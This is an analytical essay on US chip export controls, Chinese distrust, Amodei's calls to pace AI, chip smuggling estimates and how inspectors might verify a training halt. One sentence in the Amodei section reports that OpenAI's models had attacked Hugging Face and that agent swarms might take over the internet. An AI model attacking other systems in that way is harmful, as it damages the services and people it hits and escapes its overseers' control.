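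Trump's approval of H200 sales that December is worse evidence for the leverage case, because China does not seem to have given anything in return. The Carnegie Endowment points out that Trump had won the trade truce in October without offering chips, then approved the sales six weeks later. The 25 per cent surcharge brings the US government money but no Chinese concession. If American officials relax the controls whenever exporters or trade negotiators ask, Beijing can wait for relief instead of agreeing to a halt to get it.

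Beijing has leverage too. Its rare-earth restrictions frightened Washington into a détente over technology, according to Bresnick's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026). Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reported that by the end of 2025 the administration was holding back new export controls, and sanctions over Chinese cyber-espionage, for fear of upsetting the truce. The remote-access rule of November 2026 was a clear departure from that restraint, so the fear has limits. But Rhodium Group expects that Washington will probably neither enforce the controls strictly nor bargain them away consistently, partly for fear of retaliation. McGuire's case for maximum pressure does not address rare earths, although such a campaign would give China a strong reason to restrict them again.

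The Americans who might use the controls as leverage are divided. McGuire and Chung value the controls most and don't want to trade them, while the officials who have traded them did so for commercial reasons. Bills in Congress that would write the controls into law would make it harder for an administration to give them up for too little, but also harder to offer them in a deal. To use the controls to get a halt, an administration would have to refuse to sell China the chips for years and then, once China agreed to stop training, sell them over the objections of its own hawks.

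### Would Beijing believe in the relief?

Washington's reversals over the H20 and its withdrawal from the Iran deal have already given Beijing reasons to doubt such an offer. Maximum pressure would add another, because if American officials spent several years saying they had to stay as far ahead as possible, Beijing would find it hard to believe that they would give up the means of doing so.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the related problem of how the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" its rivals if AI gave it a decisive advantage. The paper discusses costly signals and "foreclosure guarantees", which are steps that would make trampling difficult or impossible. The closest equivalent for the chip controls would be chips already delivered to China.

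But delivering chips would leave the United States less time to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, a country six months behind needs 12 months to overtake a leader that has stopped, because it can no longer learn from the leader's advances as the gap closes. The leader therefore has up to 12 months to discover a secret programme and resume its own. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might, extends this to 13.5 months.

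If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, the time falls to 4.4 months. The leader then needs about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter cheating, and neither country would find the agreement worthwhile. Gan chose these figures to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data. In the model, the two countries could begin a pause even with equal computing power if monitoring cost half as much. Washington would therefore depend more on cheap and reliable inspection as it offered more chips.

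## Do the controls make Beijing distrust a halt?

Some people who want a halt think Washington should sell China more chips. They argue that the United States has plenty of leverage over China but very little of its trust, so it would be foolish to give up more trust for more leverage. If superintelligence might arrive soon, they think both countries should stop at once and work out how to proceed. They see the race between the two countries as the main obstacle and believe hostile acts, especially ones that concern AI, make the race harder to end.

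The argument depends on a prediction that Chinese leaders will accept the same ceiling on AI as the United States but never a lower one. China was behind in almost every technology in 1990 and now leads in several, so its leaders have good reason to think they can catch up in AI too. Giving up that chance would also be very hard for them politically. The Communist Party teaches in its official history that foreign powers humiliated China for a century after the First Opium War, and many Chinese conclude that a technologically backward country gets pushed around.

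If the prediction is right, the controls make a halt harder to accept in both capitals. They make Chinese leaders more suspicious of any American proposal. And the better the controls work, the bigger the lead American leaders would have to give up under equal terms.

A related argument is that the controls give China less reason to avoid becoming an outcast. Governments usually reserve sweeping bans on commercial goods for countries they treat as outcasts, such as Russia. AI chips have military uses, but so do steel and oil. If China faces such a ban without having invaded anyone, its leaders may doubt that restraint in AI would earn them better treatment. The comparison with Russia is overdrawn, because the United States has had an arms embargo on China since 1989 and still trades with it in most other goods. But the worry that restraint would go unrewarded is reasonable, and it resembles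 what Pauly found in failed threats.

How much this matters depends on how safe superintelligence would be in American hands. Someone confident that American companies would keep it under control and Chinese companies wouldn't has a reason to keep the chip controls even if they prevent a halt. Someone who thinks either country could lose control of it has much less to gain from America winning the race.

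### An equal ceiling or a frozen gap

An equal ceiling would let both countries develop AI up to the same level and no further, so China could catch up with American models, which are four to eight months ahead. A frozen gap would stop both countries where they are and preserve that lead.

If a halt froze the current gap, the United States would give up future progress but keep its lead. The halt would also be easier to police, because all frontier training would stop on the same day. But China would stay in second place for as long as the agreement lasted, which is the outcome its leaders are least likely to accept.

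An equal ceiling at the American level would require American companies to stop while Chinese companies kept training. In Gan's model, a country six months behind needs a year to overtake a leader that has stopped. American officials would have to watch China catch up for most of that year and trust it to stop at the ceiling.

The two governments would also have to agree on when China had caught up. DeepSeek's own results imply a much smaller gap than CAISI's, but under this arrangement Chinese officials would have a reason to prefer CAISI's figure, because it would let China keep training for longer.

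Setting the ceiling at the Chinese level would avoid the wait. But American companies would have to withdraw models that their customers already use, and China would have to believe that nobody had kept a copy. Washington could also close the gap in a day by giving China the best American models, but an administration that won't sell China the best chips is unlikely to do that.

The MIRI treaty has features of both arrangements. Its limit on new training is the same for both countries, but the treaty lets them keep their existing models and train them slightly further. The country with better models at signing would therefore keep most of its lead.

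Even with equal models, the United States would have more power. If both countries ran the same model on all the AI chips they have acquired since 2022, the United States could run about seven copies for each Chinese one. A Chinese government that wanted real equality might therefore ask for more chips as well as an equal ceiling, which would make the chip controls part of the negotiation.

The larger the American lead, the more the United States would give up by accepting an equal ceiling. McGuire hopes that tighter controls could extend that lead to as much as 24 months. If catching up always took twice as long as the original gap, as in Gan's example, American companies would have to stop advancing for about four years, and it is hard to imagine a president agreeing to that.

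### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

The most prominent American call to slow AI development in 2026 came with a call to tighten the controls. On 12 September, twelve days before Trump was due to meet Xi, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the internet.

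Amodei proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its competitors did. Companies in democracies would then, with their governments' help, agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, so the Chinese reaction to the essay is only indirect evidence of how Beijing would respond to a halt.

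According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei held that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, China pulls ahead, and Amodei thinks it could then dominate them militarily. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he therefore urged Washington to refuse China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to do more to stop smuggling and remote access. He also wanted action against distillation and the theft of model weights.

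Some algebra shows how the controls would pay for a slowdown. Suppose the United States is *L* months ahead, measured at its normal speed of progress. For the next *T* months American companies move at a fraction *u* of that speed and Chinese companies at a fraction *c*. The United States stays level or ahead if

*L* + (*u* − *c*) × *T* ≥ 0.

If American companies have an eight-month lead and China moves at full speed, they can slow to 78 per cent of their own full speed for three years without falling behind. If controls cut China's speed by a quarter, they can slow to 53 per cent. The controls would roughly double the possible slowdown, from 22 to 47 per cent. This assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. If Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, they would slow down somewhat when the Americans did, and Washington would need the controls less.

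However, the American lead is gone after three years in both cases. Amodei instead predicted that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). American companies can use a month of lead for extra caution or keep it as a lead, but not both. If the lead grows, American companies must be slowing down by less than the controls slow China, which is worse from Beijing's point of view than a frozen gap.

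A growing American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, argues that an overwhelming lead might look to China like a "closing window". Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought American companies were close to human-level AI. This is Fearon's commitment problem again. Bauschard also points out that Amodei is inconsistent, because he fears that advanced AI will escape human control but assumes, when he discusses China, that it will obey whichever government owns it.

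Amodei kept his position on chip controls when he returned to the subject in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described his third step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the new channel for AI incidents and proposed a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

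In December he was more open to a halt. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Supporters of a halt have reason to welcome this, but Beijing can't tell from it what would happen to the chip controls.

### Did Beijing object to the slowdown, the controls or Amodei?

Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, responded on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, the Associated Press reported. Curi and Caputo interpreted this as a rejection of the companies' calls to slow down, but the Chinese text is less clear, because Guo objected to people spreading "threat narratives" of every kind, which could mean warnings about AI or about China.

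The question Guo was answering doesn't settle it. According to Xinhua, the reporter began with the call by Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk for companies to slow frontier development. Legal Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, wrote that the question was about American companies describing China's AI as a threat. Guo's answer, as Legal Daily printed it, does not mention slowing down.

Stan was probably mistaken in reporting that MOFCOM had called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that MOFCOM used almost the same words on 9 September, three days before the essay came out. MOFCOM was replying to a warning about distillation from American security agencies.

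That statement does show that MOFCOM already objected to companies like Anthropic. The ministry accused Washington of protecting a monopoly on computing power and complained that certain American AI companies put sweeping regional restrictions in their user agreements. It also offered talks on AI risks on equal terms.

The most detailed official-sounding reply was a 13 September commentary in Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Communist Party. The commentary conceded that fast progress in AI had brought real dangers, including loss of control, and that all of humanity faced them. It objected to the order of Amodei's plan, which it described as cutting off China's supply of technology first, widening the gap, and only then negotiating a joint slowdown on American conditions. It called this a "Cold War playbook" and argued that controlling the pace of AI made no sense if China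 was left out.

This objection deserves an answer even though the newspaper has an obvious interest in making it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American research organisation, asked the Associated Press much the same question: if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" In his essays, Amodei offers China a safer world, but not chips or an equal place in that world.

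Other Chinese critics attacked Amodei's motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, said that AI companies gain political importance and a higher valuation when people think their technology will decide the fate of civilisation. But Liu said that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

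The hostility to Anthropic predated the essay. Early in 2026 the Chinese technology site 36Kr dismissed its complaints about distillation as lobbying during a contract dispute with the Pentagon, according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*. In May Anthropic published a paper describing two possible futures, including one in which the United States kept a lead of 12 to 24 months. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) attacked the company for urging Washington to slow China's progress instead of seeking dialogue. A research centre at Fudan University found that Amodei's earlier policy proposals overlapped closely with Anthropic's commercial interests. Yuyuantantian's post of 30 August, translated by the China newsletter Sinocism, contrasted the company's plans for a huge stock-market flotation with growing public opposition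 to it.

Beijing therefore had reasons to attack the essay whatever it thought of slowing down. Chinese state media had already attacked Anthropic in June, when the company was asking for tougher measures against China, not a joint slowdown. In November, both ministries condemned BIS's remote-access rule, which had nothing to do with pacing. But no American government has yet offered Beijing a joint slowdown without new restrictions, so nobody knows how it would respond. The essay wasn't an offer from the US government, and the day after it appeared, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and played down calls to slow AI development.

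### What China's AI researchers think

The dispute has also damaged Anthropic's reputation among Chinese engineers, some of whom share its fears. Irene Zhang's ChinaTalk article *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) describes a popular blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips. Liu expects AI to match that work within a year, but thinks one company slowing down alone would achieve nothing because others would build the same models anyway. Liu feels there is no choice "but to join the cruel arms race". American supporters of a halt make much the same argument about their own companies.

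Yet in the same post, Liu compared letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI to letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent but reports that most comments on Chinese technology forums supported Liu. Zhang writes that, until recently, Chinese researchers thought they and their American counterparts had the same hopes for technology and the same practical approach to business, but that many are now concluding that hostility to China drives the Americans.

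Zhang says political analysts in Beijing make a different mistake. They study company accounts and opinion polls, look for a coordinated plot against China, and underestimate how sincerely some Americans hold their beliefs. When Zhang told a Chinese acquaintance in the AI field that Amodei simply thinks democracies should dominate a technology this powerful, the acquaintance could hardly believe that was his only motive.

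A better understanding of Amodei might not reassure Beijing. It could hope that a company motivated by profit would drop its demands once it could make money in China, but it could not expect the same of someone who sincerely believes that China must not lead. Amodei has been open about this belief. He told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China", according to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026).

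Zhang's evidence comes from conversations, blogs and online comments, so it can't show how common these views are. People who post on Chinese platforms also have to consider censors, and Liu broke off one passage for that reason. None of the people Zhang describes would decide whether China joined a halt. But a halt would need Chinese researchers to advise their government on whether it was worthwhile, and to cooperate with foreign inspectors. Researchers who think AI safety is a cover for American dominance would be poor advocates for a halt.

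### What happened when Washington loosened the controls

If the controls cause distrust, relaxing them should produce some goodwill. Trump's December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China is the best available test, and it produced little visible goodwill.

Beijing signalled that Chinese companies should keep using Huawei's chips and later restricted imports of the H200, and sales stayed low. In September, nine months after Trump's decision, China's commerce ministry was still accusing Washington of monopolising computing power.

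Purchases are a poor measure of trust, though, because Beijing wants customers for Huawei and would probably protect it from Nvidia even if relations with Washington were excellent. Beijing might also have welcomed the decision as a political gesture while discouraging companies from buying.

China's willingness to talk about AI is a better measure, and by that measure the record is more favourable. The two governments had held no formal AI talks since Geneva in 2024. Five months after the H200 decision, Trump and Xi discussed new talks in Beijing, which took place in September. The timing fits the argument that loosening the controls builds trust, but it also fits Bessent's claim that China wanted to talk because it was behind, and Beall's view that Anthropic's Mythos model had made the danger more believable. The October 2025 trade truce had also improved relations before Trump said anything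 about the H200.

The offer was also a weak signal of good intentions. It left out Nvidia's best chips, and Lutnick had already said that selling China weaker ones would make its developers "addicted" to American technology. In Kydd's theory, a gesture builds trust if a hostile government would lose too much by making it, but a government that wanted to keep China dependent could have profited from this offer.

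Trump also didn't ask for anything in return. If Washington had presented the chip sales as a first step towards limits on AI, as Osgood's method would suggest, and Beijing had then refused to take even a small step of its own, that would have been evidence against the trust argument. But Chinese officials had no reason to connect the H200 with a halt.

In November 2026, Xi met Trump three days after Washington tightened the controls. China has therefore kept talking about AI both after Washington loosened the controls and after it tightened them, but neither case shows how the controls would affect an agreement that required China to stop training.

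### Would the distrust remain without the controls?

Defenders of the controls reply that the United States did the diplomatic damage in 2022 and can't undo it. They are right that Beijing won't forget the last four years if Washington changes its rules tomorrow. But Zhang's reporting suggests that the damage is still growing, at least among researchers, many of whom seem to have turned against American AI companies only recently. Chinese officials probably learn less about American motives from later rounds of controls than they did from the first. They can still learn a great deal from what Americans say about the controls, especially when someone calls for a joint slowdown and a wider American lead in the same essay.

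A stronger reply is that China has many reasons for distrust besides the chip controls. It suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, and it saw the United States abandon the Iran deal. Lifting every chip control would leave these problems in place and give China more computing power to use if a halt failed. Even so, the controls bear directly on a halt, because limits on training would probably work by limiting compute, which Washington has been denying China since 2022. Chinese officials who have spent years fighting American limits on compute would find it hard to see a treaty full of such limits as something new.

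Defenders also point out that enemies have signed verified agreements before. The Americans and Soviets did so while aiming thousands of warheads at each other, relying on inspections rather than each other's word. This is good evidence that a halt doesn't require friendship. But the terms of those agreements matter as much as the inspections, because it is easier to accept an enemy's inspectors when the agreement doesn't leave you permanently behind. The INF Treaty left both countries with none of the missiles it covered, and the 1963 test ban let the Soviet Union keep improving its weapons underground.

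China stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996, when it was far behind the United States. This is the closest precedent for a halt that would freeze China's disadvantage in AI, and it counts against the claim that China will sign only an agreement that sets an equal ceiling for both countries. But China may have stopped because it already had the weapons designs it needed. If so, its leaders might accept second place in AI only once they thought their own models were good enough, and the chip controls are meant to delay that moment.

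## How does chip smuggling weaken later verification?

The chip controls have created a black market, and inspectors verifying a halt would have trouble finding smuggled chips. To judge whether China's baseline declaration was complete, the United States would need to know how many chips China has. It doesn't know, and the Chinese government may not know either.

### Counting what is missing

Inspectors could start with a subtraction:

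chips unexplained = chips made − chips declared and inspected − chips retired

Suppose factories have made 20 million AI chips. Inspectors have seen 18.5 million of them in declared data centres and have proof that owners destroyed another million. That leaves 500,000 unexplained. Some might be in a secret data centre, in warehouses, in clusters too small to declare or on rubbish tips. Others might never have existed because someone counted a shipment twice.

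Smuggling makes sales records wrong about where chips are, though not about how many exist. If a company in Malaysia buys a chip and someone diverts it to Shenzhen, the records still place it in Malaysia. Inspectors there would notice it was missing, but inspectors in China would have no reason to look for it. China's declaration could match every known sale to China and still leave out the whole smuggled stock. To check the declaration, negotiators would need records from Malaysia, Singapore and other countries that might not have signed the agreement.

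Outsiders make large mistakes even when estimating how many AI chips have been made, which should be the easiest figure to get right because only a few companies make them. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's shipments from the company's revenue and chip prices, then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips by October 2025. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had in effect counted Oracle's chips twice, and cut its estimate of the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. That correction was larger than its central estimate of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

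Inspectors with access to factory records would do better, but they would have to be extremely accurate. Out of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, 100,000 missing chips are 0.5% of the total and 1,000 are 0.005%. Chinese production would be harder to verify because Beijing controls the factories' records. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, China would hide almost 90,000 H100-equivalents if it understated that output by a tenth.

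Sales records are less reliable than production records, partly because Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through intermediaries, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* explains. In one American case, a buyer named Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from the computer maker Lenovo for about $160 million through a company called Hao Global. Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who lied about its identity and compliance with the rules. Prosecutors believe about 1,800 of Hao Global's chips reached China, but an inspector relying on Lenovo's records would have looked for them in the United States.

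The owners of smuggled chips also have good reasons not to declare them. The US government could blacklist them and use the serial numbers to trace their suppliers. They have less to fear from Chinese law, since selling controlled chips is legal inside China. Some would not want foreign inspectors on their premises in any case. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

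Retired chips may be the hardest entry to check. Nvidia says it does not service or repair restricted chips, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*, so it does not learn when a smuggled chip fails. The MIRI treaty's requirement of certified destruction would stop an owner from listing working chips as retired, but it would also make chips honestly discarded in 2024 look like hidden ones.

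### Does Beijing know the total?

Chinese agencies hold a surprising amount of information about smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Tax invoices show that Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, obtained about 300 servers containing banned chips and sold them to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. C4ADS also found the universities' purchases in government records.

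However, nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether officials have combined these records. Customs officers might know that a crate contained servers without knowing which chips were inside, and the universities' chips were part of much larger contracts. If the Chinese government wanted to declare everything, it would have to search for chips that its own companies had kept quiet about for years.

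This makes an incomplete declaration hard to interpret. If American intelligence found 5,000 undeclared chips in a Chinese company's data centre, Beijing could say, perhaps truthfully, that it hadn't known about them. Washington could reply that Beijing should have known from the customs and tax records. A government hiding chips it knew about might submit the same list as an honest government with poor records.

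### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Published estimates range from tens of thousands of chips to more than a million H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US officials | Not given | 25,000 chips | Not given | Not public |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Simulation based on known cases |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Extension of the CNAS estimate |
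| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Diversion cases combined with black-market sales |

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, simulated the two kinds of large-scale smuggling it considered most likely under different assumptions about the number and size of orders. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' stock claims implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS warns that these figures are patchy and probably unreliable.

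Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The export-side estimate starts with the chips in indictments and news reports, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowers this figure to allow for false allegations and failed deliveries, then raises it to allow for undiscovered schemes, which gives a median of about 530,000. The China-side estimate multiplies the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each one sells, which gives a median of about 700,000.

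Most of the uncertainty comes from undiscovered schemes. In its central case, Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all diversion, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. If they have found 10 per cent, the known cases imply a total eight times as large as if they have found 80 per cent. Epoch AI then averages its two estimates, which makes the final range narrower than either of them. That range is probably a little too narrow, because both estimates rely on what journalists and prosecutors happened to find, and the black-market model borrows from CNAS. ChinaTalk also built on the CNAS figure, so the broad agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks.

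The officials' figure of 25,000 chips now seems far too low. Bloomberg published it in a story about Chinese plans for data centres with more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, a number that people familiar with the American investigations doubted any network could smuggle. Since then, prosecutors have charged several employees of the American server maker Supermicro in a scheme involving $2.5 billion of hardware. According to the indictment, $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 alone. That is about 16,000 chips in two months, using Epoch AI's estimate of the price per chip. The defendants may be acquitted, but officials seem to have underestimated the trade while they were actively looking for it.

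Very little of this trade appears in public records. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, about half a per cent of the sum in the Supermicro case.

### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed inquiry

By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations, according to a joint statement from the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026). Singapore charged three men in early 2025 over servers worth $390 million, and an executive in November 2026 over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported. A prosecution can improve the records, because investigators who catch a smuggler often learn about earlier shipments.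 But prosecutors can prove that someone broke the law without finding every chip.

The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed is the best-documented example of how hard the chips are to count. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but when Nvidia catalogued the hardware at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person. Yet *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that Bloomberg found at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Malaysian records of Megaspeed's imports in November 2025. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's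 purchases through hardware partners, which it had given to American officials, was 50,000 too low.

In mid-November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything in the right place. In December it said it had checked more warehouses and found missing hardware there, but did not say how much. Nvidia also told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

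Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with the inspections and has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). Malaysian customs and trade officials are investigating whether the company's local subsidiary sent chips abroad (AsiaOne, *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix*, 2026). In late November the United States added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List (Shilov, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, 2026).

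Nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed's chips went to China. But two years after the investigation began, nobody has publicly accounted for tens of thousands of them, even though Nvidia and three governments have looked. Inspectors under a halt would have stronger powers than Nvidia had, including the right to see every declared chip. But they would be working in China, where the authorities might be less helpful than Singapore's.

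### What Jensen Huang told the Senate

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that anyone was diverting the company's most advanced chips to China. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, which was looking into chip smuggling, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

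Huang said that Nvidia had complied with the export rules and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. He blamed a supply chain too complicated to follow. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying the diverted chips came "from our customers' customers' customer". He said Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from the press, like everyone else.

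This testimony makes it less likely that negotiators could get a full account of the world's chips from Nvidia. Huang has an interest in making the supply chain sound hard to follow, because a company that can't trace its chips is less to blame for where they go. But Nvidia's undercount of Megaspeed's purchases suggests the difficulty is real. Nvidia can probably say how many chips it made and who bought them first. To trace later owners, inspectors would need records from server makers, distributors and cloud companies, and any of those records could be missing or false.

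Huang also explained that Nvidia became suspicious because Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let it look inside all the boxes of computers containing its chips. These computers often stay boxed for weeks or months before anyone installs them. Uninstalled chips use no electricity and do no work that an inspector could detect, so inspectors would have to open the boxes to count them.

### What a hidden stock could do

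If a hidden H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 1,000 of them would reach the MIRI treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 29 days. A violator with 100,000 of these chips could perform 10^26 operations in the same time.

The table adds the electricity each site would need, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server and the cooling.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^26 | Share of Epoch AI's central estimate | Power |
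|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 79 years | 0.015% | 0.14 MW |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 0.15% | 1.4 MW |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 289 days | 1.5% | 14 MW |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 15% | 140 MW |

These times are two and a half times as long as those calculated from the figures of Scher and colleagues, who assume that the cheater would use less precise and therefore faster arithmetic.

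A cheat could break the treaty's limit with a tiny fraction of the smuggled chips. One known smuggler handled a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a single Chinese customer. Those chips could exceed the limit of 10^24 operations in 12 days, though that would not bring their owner near the frontier.

A training run of 10^26 operations would be far more serious. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. So 100,000 hidden chips could train a model on the scale of a leading 2026 model in a month. Most of Megaspeed's 50,000 unaccounted-for chips seem to be newer and faster than the H100, so Epoch AI counts the 50,000 as about 111,000 H100-equivalents. If someone had them all in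 one place, they could perform 10^26 operations in 26 days.

However, the smuggled chips probably aren't all in one place. Smugglers sell many of them a few hundred at a time, and the chips in a single training run need fast connections to one another. To use most of the smuggled stock for one model, a company or the Chinese government would have to collect chips from many owners, which would take time and attract attention. It would also need skilled researchers and the results of many smaller experiments. The total smuggled stock therefore sets an upper limit on secret training, but the largest single hidden site is a better guide to the danger.

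Better algorithms would make hidden chips more dangerous over time. If the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, 10,000 hidden chips would need 289 days to match a model trained with 10^26 operations at the start of a halt, but only 96 days a year later. This assumes that the country hiding the chips could continue research on algorithms in secret or copy it from someone else.

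### Would a secret data centre stay secret?

Choussat and Khoja are more optimistic. They expect satellite images, electricity use and audits of chip suppliers to expose any large secret project. Scher and colleagues would add intelligence work and whistleblowers.

Their argument is convincing for the largest sites. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would use about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes and need large cooling equipment, a substation and probably years of construction. Without inspectors or spy satellites, Epoch AI has estimated the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre, which is slightly smaller. American intelligence agencies would be unlikely to miss such a site, although they might struggle to prove which chips were inside.

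Satellites are less useful for finding a site with 10,000 chips. It would use 14 megawatts, as an ordinary commercial data centre might, and a photograph of the roof wouldn't show whether the machines inside were training a model or storing bank records. Electricity records could narrow the search if inspectors could trust the Chinese power companies that supplied them. A site with 1,000 chips would use 1.4 megawatts, which a factory or hospital might also use, so satellites and electricity records would probably both miss it.

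Production records could reveal that 100,000 chips were missing even if the chips were spread over 1,000 buildings, but wouldn't show where they were. A 1 per cent error in the records could also hide 200,000 chips, which is more than satellites are likely to miss.

The chance that someone will report a secret project depends more on how many people it involves than on how many chips it uses. A project to match the frontier would need many engineers, some of whom might report it, but a dozen loyal employees could look after 1,000 chips. CNAS recommends paying people who report smuggling, modelled on an American programme that gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty in securities fraud cases. That could work well in the United States or Singapore. In China, an engineer who passed information to foreigners would risk being charged with espionage, unless the halt agreement protected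 people who spoke to inspectors.

Inspectors would therefore be likely to catch a Chinese attempt to build a secret rival to the largest American data centres, but much less likely to catch a company that broke the training limit with a few thousand smuggled chips. These smaller violations may be tolerable if the halt is meant to stop either country from racing ahead, but they may not be if the danger is that one more training run somewhere will produce a model nobody can control.

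### Amnesty

Letting owners declare smuggled chips without punishment could improve the accounts. As with the threats discussed earlier, an owner should declare only if (*d* − *c*) × *P* is greater than *K*, where *d* is the chance of punishment if the owner hides the chips, *c* is the chance of punishment if the owner declares them, *P* is the penalty, and *K* is what the owner would lose under inspection.

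If the United States punished everyone who declared smuggled chips, *c* would be 1 and no penalty for hiding them would persuade anyone to declare. A fully credible amnesty would reduce *c* to 0. If inspectors then found a quarter of hidden chips, the same share that Epoch AI assumes for smuggling, owners would declare once the penalty was more than four times what secrecy was worth to them. If owners still saw a one-in-ten chance of punishment after declaring, the penalty would have to be almost seven times that value.

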